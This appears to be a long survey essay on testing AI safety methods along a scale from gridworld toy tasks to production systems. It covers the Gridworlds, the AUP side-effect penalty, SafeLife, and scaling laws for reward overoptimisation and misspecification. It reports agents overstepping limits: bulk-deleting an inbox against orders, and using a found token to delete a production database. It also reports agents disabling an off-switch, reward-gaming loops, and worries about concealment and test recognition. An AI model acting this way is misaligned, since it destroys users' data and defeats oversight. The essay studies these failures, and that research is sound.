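# Testing AI safety methods on a graded scale of problems, from toy tasks to high-stakes ones

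## What a graded scale of safety tests is for

AI safety research looks for ways to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Much of it now concerns agents, which are language models (the programs behind chatbots) connected to tools that let them send email, edit files or run commands on a computer. Researchers with an idea for making an agent safer have to decide where to test it. A test on a harmless puzzle is easy to run, but success there gives little reason to trust the idea with a bank's payment system. Testing it on the payment system itself would show whether it works there, but could harm the bank's customers.

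The natural compromise is to start with a toy problem and make it slightly harder each time the safety method works, until researchers trust the method to protect something important.

A *safety heuristic* is a rule or training method that researchers expect to reduce unsafe behaviour because experience supports it, though nobody has proved that it works. A *toy problem* is a small artificial task whose right answer the researchers know completely. A *high-stakes task* is one in which a single failure can do serious or irreversible harm. A *test scale* is a series of test problems, called *levels*, that increase in difficulty and are meant to lead from harmless toy problems to the real task. This approach to testing depends on *transfer*, which means that a result at one level holds at a harder or more realistic one.

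Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) outlined an early version of such a scale in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Public argument about AI accidents at the time focused on imagined superintelligent machines, and they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They listed five: damaging side effects, gaming the reward, supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous trial and error, and conditions unlike those in training. For side effects, they proposed an agent that must move a block past many vases, with no instruction about the vases. The layout would change at random in every round so that the agent could not memorise a safe path. If a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings saved the vases, researchers would move on to real environments, where more could be damaged, and finally check that the penalty carried over to entirely new applications. The paper reported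 no results for these proposals. They also expected that some real-world trials would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complicated situations perfectly.

### One rule on four levels

One example of a safety method is the rule "ask a person before any step that cannot be undone". Amodei and colleagues discussed a similar rule and saw two difficulties. The agent may take risky actions too often, or too quickly, for a person to judge them. It must also be a good judge of which actions are risky, or it will not know when to ask. The four levels below are invented for illustration, but each has a close counterpart in a real test or a real accident.

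The simplest test is a puzzle on a grid of squares. The agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. A move is reversible if later moves can restore the previous position. On a small grid, a computer can list every position and check every move, so the researchers know exactly when the agent should ask. They measure the share of irreversible moves that the agent made without asking and the share of reversible moves at which it asked anyway. They need the second measure because an agent that asks before every move never breaks the rule but is useless. Researchers have run real experiments in grid worlds of this kind. The grid leaves out most of what makes the rule hard to follow, because the agent sees the whole board, the instructions have one meaning, and "cannot be undone" can be defined in one sentence.

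A simulated inbox adds language and other people. The agent receives invented emails and a vague request to tidy up. It can move a message to the trash, delete it permanently, or send a reply that can't be taken back, and the researchers record whether it asks first. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios like this about files, calendars, messages and purchases. Some come in pairs meant to differ only in whether the action can be undone. For example, the agent either moves a picture to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days or deletes the same picture permanently. The ten models tested acted without checking less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. So the models did respond to whether an action could be undone, though some only weakly. The estimate is rough because the pairs come from only three families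 of scenario and some accidentally differ in a second feature.

Pochampally also presented 48 of the scenarios in two versions. In one, the model judged an action that somebody else proposed. In the other, it had to do the job itself with tools. Every model asked less often when it did the job, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two versions differed in several respects, but a researcher who had tested only the models' judgments would have badly overestimated how often they ask.

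A simulated inbox is also small, which mattered in a case described by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, whose account Willison (2026) reproduced. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This worked well on what she called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a process in which the software condenses earlier material to fit the model's limited working memory, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and ignored three messages telling it to stop, until she ran to her computer. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*, she called it a "rookie mistake". Testing on the toy inbox probably could not have revealed the problem, because the failure began with the size of the real one.

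The third level is a sandboxed company server. A sandbox is an isolated computer system in which an agent's actions cannot affect anything outside. The agent has a command line, a database and a routine job such as freeing disk space. The researchers log each command and compare the files before and after, so they can score what the agent did, whatever it reported. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on its 2026 coding model, describes a real test for destructive actions, which OpenAI designed itself. Requests as plain as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that erase work. OpenAI found that its coding models attempted such actions more often when they came across edits that the user had made in the meantime. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

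The fourth level is a live production system with real customers. Unlike a sandbox, it has the untidiness of a working company, such as forgotten passwords, undocumented settings and colleagues' half-finished work. Researchers can still count how often the agent asks permission and how often people refuse, but they may discover only from the damage that it should have asked. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent met a login problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, which did not ask for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume. The agent later generated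 a text attributing the deletion to a guess that only the staging system, a rehearsal copy, would be affected. Such explanations are weak evidence of what happened inside a model, but if this one is right, the agent treated the fourth level as if it were the third.

### Four requirements

Each of these levels is a reasonable place to test the rule, but Yue's inbox shows that a series of reasonable tests is not enough. Four further conditions must hold before success at the lowest level is good evidence about the highest level.

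Researchers must be able to see failures and score them, which can be difficult. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair safe to carry out and the other not. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, then noticed that the rebooking instructions made no sense and declined to continue. Their closing messages looked like good behaviour, even though they had already cancelled the flight. To catch such failures, Liu and colleagues checked the log for the irreversible action and had a second language model grade the closing message. They gave credit only when an agent got both tasks in a pair right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

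A cruder score can be a poor *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for the quantity that matters. Pochampally showed this with a three-line rule that looked for certain risky words. The rule matched the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs where an important feature changed.

The failures must also have the same cause as in the real task. A test that meets this condition is a *meaningful problem*, whether or not it looks realistic. The most direct way to build one is to start from real accidents. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised, and derives 286 sandbox tasks from them. The researchers left the forbidden action technically possible, placed the temptation in ordinary material such as files and messages,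 and kept a simulated user available to answer questions. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they did not. This is encouraging for the rule about asking, but it is only a correlation, and the agents may have asked more often on the easier tasks. The link to real causes is also looser than it may appear from the total of 286, because 242 of the tasks are variations made from the original 44 by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

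Each step up the scale must be small enough for results at one level to predict results at the next. People usually assume this and seldom measure it. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that nobody had systematically measured how much passing a simulated test reveals about physical deployment, so they replayed matched scenarios in real smart homes. Within a single run, the agent could complete its task and still report a result that differed from what had physically happened. But the failures had a pattern. The researchers built a risk profile from some measured trials, fixed it in advance, and used it to predict failures on a path they had never physically tested. It beat a simpler baseline in all eleven held-out sessions. Predicting from one level to another therefore seems possible once researchers have measured some cases at both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*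 (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, recommends moving up only when a safety claim has held up under the added realism, and using physical failures to correct the lower-level simulations.

Finally, tests at the top level must closely resemble the real task without its potential for harm. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists this among the core open challenges for robots, because a failed test can injure someone and existing simulators represent human behaviour and real physics poorly. Researchers disagree about whether evidence from harmless tests can ever justify the first dangerous use.

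### Why the requirements conflict

Toy tasks make it possible to know the right answer in every case, while realistic tests are more likely to share causes with real failures. The rule about asking before an action "that cannot be undone" shows how quickly the right answer becomes uncertain as tests get more realistic. On the grid, a computer can label every move correctly. In Pochampally's scenarios, which are still short and artificial, three human annotators all gave the same label in 79 of 156 cases. At PocketOS, Crane did not know thirty hours after the deletion whether anyone could reverse it. The data was eventually recovered, so even afterwards it was unclear whether the rule covered the deletion.

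Testing only where the answer is clear can also mislead. When Pochampally wrote out an explicit policy that determined the correct decision, the three models he tried scored between 97.3% and 100%. Those scores alone would suggest that agents know when to ask. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to cybersecurity, describes a similar problem. Twelve of the papers evaluated their methods in contrived or overly simple environments, from which the results may not transfer. Thirty-nine used sufficiently realistic ones, so the problem is avoidable, at least in a field where a laboratory can run much the same software as the networks it wants to protect.

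Realism also conflicts with harmlessness. The PocketOS accident required a token with real power over live data, and a test containing such a token would be dangerous. A copy with a harmless token avoids the danger, but researchers must then deliberately build in the confusion between rehearsal and live data, which they can do only if they have thought of it.

Using smaller steps also has drawbacks. Four levels have three gaps between them, so a result with an independent 90% chance of holding across each gap has about a 73% chance of holding across all three. Splitting one of these gaps in two helps only if the result has more than about a 95% chance of holding across each half, and every extra level is another test to build and score.

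### Four reasons for doubt

All this concerns the tests. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave four reasons for doubt that concern the systems under test. He began from car safety, where crash tests and quiet roads reveal most faults before they matter much, and argued that AI may not oblige:

- A system that has learned to hide its misconduct looks the same as one that has stopped misbehaving, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed for clean.
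- A system that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once it has power over them, like the daughters of King Lear.
- The systems available for study may lack the abilities behind the feared behaviour, so that experiments on them resemble testing human medicine on mice.
- Systems far more capable than any person may act in ways that nobody can foresee, as with a first contact with extraterrestrials.

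The second of these becomes more pressing if a model can tell an evaluation from real use, an ability called *test recognition*. The comparison with mice has weakened since 2022, at least for everyday failures. Zhang and colleagues found overstepping in all 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort that they tried. But they set out to study agents with no hostile aims, so their results do not address the worry about concealment.

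## Toy environments with a known right answer

The lowest level of a test scale is a world so small that its designers know everything that can happen in it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine such worlds from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent learns by trial and error to earn more points. In most of the grids, reaching a goal square earns 50 points and each step loses one, so shorter routes to the goal score higher.

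The designers gave each grid two scores. The agent learns from the *reward* but never sees the *performance function*, which measures how well it does what the designers want, which is to complete the task safely. In five of the grids the two scores differ, so an agent can earn points by misbehaving. In the other four they agree, and the difficulty comes from circumstances such as a changed map.

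### How the learning agents did

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid.

In the off-switch grid, the agent crosses a warehouse through a corridor with a square that halts it half the time. A halted agent loses a point per step until the round ends after 100 steps. A button disables the halting square, but pressing it takes a few extra steps. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, because people sometimes need to stop a machine. The reward favours pressing it, since a halted round scores about -100 and a completed one about +40. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow left it alone and went straight down the corridor, as theory predicted for algorithms of its type. For this to happen, the researchers had to make sure that when a halt overrode Rainbow's move, the algorithm learned from the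 move that took place and not the one it had chosen.

In the side-effect grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. The performance function subtracts ten points for a box in a corner, but the agent's reward includes no such penalty. Both algorithms pushed the box into the corner.

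In the changed-environment grid, which has no hidden penalty, the agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. The designers then shift the bridge by one square for the test. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the test and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole round.

DeepMind's own summary, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), called these results unsurprising because the algorithms were not designed for such problems. The grids were meant for testing better algorithms. Leike, Martic and colleagues described them as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that behaves unsafely here is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment. They claimed much less about algorithms that pass, since a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove that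 there are none. They also ruled out training an agent on the hidden score. They wanted a general heuristic, such as a bias towards reversible actions, that would work on grids its inventors had never seen.

### A penalty for changing what is possible

Amodei and colleagues had imagined a penalty for disturbing the surroundings that would save the vases without mentioning them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worked one out and called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. They reasoned that a harmful side effect usually makes many other goals harder to achieve. Spilled paint, for example, spoils every plan that needs a clean floor. So the designers pick a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals, and charge the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

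$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*s* is the current situation, *a* is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. *R* is the ordinary reward. *Q_i(s,a)* is the most total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* first. The sum on top is the penalty. Dividing by the sum below makes the result independent of the units, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

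Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Knocking the vase over is quicker and earns 1.0, and going round it earns 0.9. Treat each route as a single action, with three auxiliary goals and these invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Go round the vase | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand beside an unbroken vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the window | 10 | 9 | 10 |
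| Reach the door | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Going round the vase changes the values by 1 in total, and breaking it changes them by 11. The penalty is λ times the change, divided by 30, the sum of the values for doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, going round scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/30, or about 0.88. Breaking the vase scores 1.0 − 0.67 × 11/30, or about 0.75, so the robot goes round. If λ is below 0.3, the robot breaks the vase.

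The result also depends on the goals. Without the first row, both actions change the values by 1, and the robot breaks the vase however large λ is. In the grids, Turner and colleagues gave each auxiliary goal a random value for every possible state, so they didn't have to think of the vase in advance. Breaking something makes every state in which it is intact unreachable, which lowers the best attainable value of almost any such goal. In a grid with a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner, five random goals were enough to prevent this.

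Two design choices matter for safety. First, the penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the robot is penalized for the door's rise from 10 to 11. Escaping shutdown makes an agent better able to pursue nearly any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Second, the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If the comparison were instead with a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back to cancel the penalty.

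The method had limits even in the grids. Reaching the goal ends the round, after which no auxiliary goal is attainable, so the penalty equals the entire sum in the denominator and the final reward of 1 becomes 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent therefore never finishes its task. The simplest version also disabled an off-switch when it had two steps to do so. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so for the goal of staying switched on, acting now is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249. The formula gives a change of only 1, although the real difference is between staying on and shutting down. Comparing imagined futures several steps long gives a much larger penalty, but this requires a model of the environment. The planning agents in the 2019 experiments had a perfect model, which nobody has for a real setting such as an office.

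### From the grids to SafeLife

SafeLife is the next level up. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. An agent moves through this world and earns points for creating or removing certain cells, while fragile green patterns stand in its way. SafeLife has billions of states, random events and many things to damage, whereas the earlier grids had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to such large, changing worlds. About six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried applying it to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

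The researchers had to change the method because learning how well the agent could pursue random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long. They had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million steps on its real task with the penalty. The researchers raised the penalty's strength gradually, because a penalty that is too strong too early teaches the agent to stand still.

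The hidden score survived the move. At the end of a round, SafeLife compares the green cells with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state:

| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, against no penalty | Reward with AUP, against no penalty | Simple penalty, against AUP |
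|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, still world, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells, still world | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, still world, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while new ones keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

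The heuristic transferred, but unevenly. It reduced damage on all four tasks, though the best figure comes from the only task on which the researchers had tuned its settings. The last column shows a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to move up a test scale by keeping whatever works best at each level. In the still worlds, where almost any change to the starting state is damage, the simple penalty caused about as little harm as AUP, or less. In worlds that change by themselves, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. Researchers who cared most about side effects and had tested only still worlds could easily have kept the wrong method.

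In the grids, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate check on one task, side effects tended to rise as the number of training levels grew. Yet even when every round took place in a new level, AUP at its worst setting caused less damage than training without a penalty. As the researchers increased the final strength of the penalty, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. The penalty shapes only what the agent ends up learning, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

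### Penalties for language-model agents

AUP has hardly been applied to language models. It needs a value for every auxiliary goal after every possible action, and nobody can compute these values for an agent that writes emails. The closest attempt, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), keeps the form of the penalty but replaces those values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, that compare each proposed action with a cautious default.

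Others have penalised side effects directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit penalty reduced the harmful share of risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, as the overall rate of favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) reports a stronger effect from penalising breaches of rules that a program can check, such as reading a record before changing it or not repeating a request that somebody has just refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned their tasks but broke the rules. With the penalty, they kept a high success rate and almost never broke the rules on simple administration and customer-service tasks.

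Both experiments lack what made AUP interesting, because their designers specified in advance which harm or rule counted. That is a sensible way to prevent known harms, but it gives no evidence about how well a general penalty prevents harms that nobody listed.

### Language models in the old grids

Researchers have also put language models into the toy worlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote all nine grids as text and gave four models the board, the agent's position and the available moves, but not the goal. On the off-switch grid, a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before acting reached about the maximum hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the halting square for an object to collect, walked into it and, when the round stopped, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It did what the designers wanted,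 but for a reason that would be useless elsewhere. A known right answer is therefore not enough on its own, since a researcher who looked only at the score would have moved the model to the next level.

In the boat-race grid, the agent should sail laps round a track, but it can earn the same points by stepping back and forth over one marker. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, settled into that loop. This result is hard to interpret because the prompt didn't tell the model to sail laps, so it may not have known that it should. When Çağatan and Zhao told one of the other models to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, against 48 for the reasoning version of Qwen3, which received no such instruction. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main cause of the failures. However, it seems to account for a good part of the failure in the model they instructed.

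Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments avoid some of this difficulty. The two trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of four grids. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores. After training, the two larger models reached about 22 visible points in the boat race while their hidden score ended near zero, so the gap came from the training. Finer feedback about individual steps, tested on two other grids, did not help the models discover the safe route. Training succeeded most clearly on the lava grid, where models of every size did well and both algorithms had failed in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao plan to test transfer to agents with tools as a next step.

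Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tried to move one level up the scale by testing five of the grids alongside five office-like counterparts in text, such as a database migration. After a few attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash was told which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and wrote itself rules for the next round. Before the warnings, both models mostly took the shortcut on the side-effect grid, which earned 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones. With the warnings, they typically found the detour, which earned 43 on both scores. In the office versions, both models had stopped triggering warnings by the second round. Models that reflected on the reward alone sometimes got worse. In the boat race, Claude's typical hidden score was 20 with no reflection and −10 with reward-only reflection.

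This is evidence of transfer, but only over a small step. The office tasks copy the safety problems of the grids, and a program that knows the hidden score issues the warnings. Gallego responds that a human reviewer can often recognise a dangerous step without being able to write the rule against it. That is plausible, but reviewers make mistakes. When he added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, performance fell by 15% on average across the grids, and by 59% on a grid that tests whether the agent behaves the same when its supervisor is away.

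Agents can also memorise a fixed map. Pihlakas and Pyykkö regard the 2017 suite as arguably oversimplified in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2025). They have extended its code with random layouts, separate maps for training and testing, and several aims at once, such as eating enough but not too much. Researchers can also enlarge the map or add objects later to see whether a safe agent stays safe.

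### What a complete score leaves out

All these experiments need someone to write the hidden score. In the side-effect grid, the designer can do this with one line that subtracts ten points for a box in a corner, because nothing else in that world matters. For a real task, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged, the performance function exists only implicitly in what people want, and neither the agent nor its designer can consult it. If the designer could, they would train the agent on it and need no heuristic.

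SafeLife's score is more elaborate but relies on the same kind of decision by its designers, who chose to count changing green cells as damage and removing red ones as the job. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that applies across many settings. This is also hard in an inbox, where deleting the same newsletter may be tidying up for one owner and a loss for another. Leike and colleagues said that each performance function was tailored to its own grid, and that generalising them was mostly an open research question. A toy environment can therefore show whether a heuristic avoids what the designers defined as damage. Whether that definition is right is a separate and often harder problem.

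### Should the problems come from accidents?

Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the standard problems misdescribe how systems fail. They looked for real cases of three of the problems Amodei and colleagues had listed.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was distracted by a phone. The case resembles the grid with the absent supervisor, except that Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards and rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck in Florida. The driver could override the system at any moment, which is the property that the off-switch grid tests, but he was not ready to act. The Board's findings included overreliance on automation.

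Another of their cases is a cancer adviser, built on IBM's Watson, that cost a Texas hospital $62 million. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journals, and it could not adapt when doctors revised their guidelines based on four lung-cancer patients in a drug trial. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in specifying, integrating and maintaining systems, and should check their list of problems against real cases.

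This is a serious objection to treating success in a gridworld as evidence of safety. An agent that never disabled its off-switch would not have helped the Tesla driver, whose off-switch worked. It is a weaker objection to using toys at all, because past accidents cannot supply examples of failures that have not happened yet. None of the systems in Raji and Dobbe's cases had learned to get round a restriction, and Leike and colleagues chose their problems with much more capable future agents in mind.

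Toy environments also allow experiments that accidental failures do not. Çağatan and Zhao point out that most recent cases of reward gaming were discovered after the fact, in models too large or too secret for outsiders to retrain. In a gridworld, researchers can produce the failure whenever they like, change one part of the setup and train again, much as they can when they plant a flaw in a model on purpose. Çağatan and Zhao used this approach to trace the boat-race loop to training.

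A toy environment can combine the two approaches by reproducing the cause of an accident in a small setting. In the absent-supervisor grid, a coin toss decides whether anyone is watching, but the Tesla driver was in the car the whole time and had come to rely on the machine. A toy environment closer to his accident would let the supervisor's attention fade as the agent's record improved, and would score the supervisor and agent together.

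## What happens as test difficulty is raised

Researchers can move up from a toy environment by optimising harder against a score, using a more capable agent, widening the skill gap between the agent and its supervisor, or setting longer tasks. If failures grow smoothly as one of these increases, results at lower levels help predict results at higher ones, but if failures start suddenly at a threshold, tests below it give no warning. Researchers have studied all four, mostly one at a time, and have found both gradual and sudden failures.

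### Optimising harder against a score

Developers commonly train language models against a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training past some point produces answers that score higher but are worse, a problem called reward-model overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this effect changes with the amount of optimisation, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

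Measuring the gap with real people would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

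The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means more pressure. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which describes how far the chosen answers have drifted from what the original model would normally write. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. They wrote *d* for its square root and found that the gold score follows

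$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *R* is the average improvement over the original model, α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and then declines.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy's score rises as 1.2*d*. The straight line is a simplification, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly linearly but could not fit them well.

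| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Proxy score | True (gold) score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at about 147 answers, while the proxy score keeps rising. At 60,000 answers the true score has lost a third of its gain, and at about 24 million it would have lost all of it. Anyone who watched only the proxy score, or stopped testing at 20 answers, would miss this decline.

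Still, the decline is gradual, and the formula lets researchers predict it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The coefficients α and β also change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so researchers can estimate the peak for an untested size from the sizes they have tested. This is close to what a test scale should provide, but someone has to measure the true score at the lower levels.

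The smooth curve is an average over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice among ten answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 described a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. In a high-stakes task, individual answers do the damage, and the curve gives little information about any one of them.

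Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the peak. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the truth and the noise have equal variance, then on average half of any gain on the proxy is real, and the true score never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must be wrong about the kinds of answers that selection favors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They attribute most of β to failures of this kind.

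The curve has a similar shape for other training methods, but the formula changes. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the best fit was *d*(α − β log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

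#### How much optimisation is safe

A common precaution is to keep the trained model close to the original by penalising the KL divergence between them. In the 2022 experiments this did not improve the trade-off. The true score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Collecting new human labels during training looked more promising in theory, but they did not test it. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final score by β*d* log *k*.

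How far a model can safely move depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the allowed KL. As long as *K* is below log *M*, more optimisation can pay off. Beyond that, the data has nothing more to give and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* fitted the measured peaks closely, and a plain log *M* fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about a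 quarter. A hundred times more data therefore buys a modest extension of the safe range. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test this with human preferences or with full reinforcement learning.

These results cover models that find the proxy's mistakes by accident. Gao and colleagues said that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and that the laws might not hold for models that could. They advised "caution when using these results for extrapolation".

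### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden changes by making agents more capable while leaving a flawed reward in place. They used four simulators: road traffic, COVID outbreak response, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulators, each wrong in a plausible way. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, some measured a concern by the wrong quantity, and some measured it in only part of the system. They raised capability mainly by enlarging the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

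In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the designers want short journeys but reward high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic, slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the controlled car merges, all of them average 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 average 22 and it averages zero, so the overall average is 20.9. That is 4.5% higher, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

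This helps explain why a smooth rise in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. An agent follows the highest-reward strategy it can find. When one with higher reward comes within reach, the agent can switch to it completely, and the new strategy need not resemble the old one. The smaller agents' merging does not gradually worsen before the switch.

The other cases are more mixed. In the insulin simulator, the true reward fell with no sudden drop. The proxy counted only health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin, which cost the patient more than the avoided hospital visits saved. In the COVID simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions before infections were visible, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the designers included political cost in the true reward but not in the proxy,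 so someone who cared less about political cost would call the larger agent better. In Riverraid, rewarding a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible mostly worked. More capable agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward, although some exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have caught the problem. In most of the environments it was strongly positive, even among agents that exploited the gap between the two rewards. Pan and colleagues also tried detecting the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. On the motorway task with the average-speed reward, two of the three detectors they reported ranked bad agents above good ones 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The third did so 71%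 of the time. Each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task. The researchers concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

### Jumps that come from the metric

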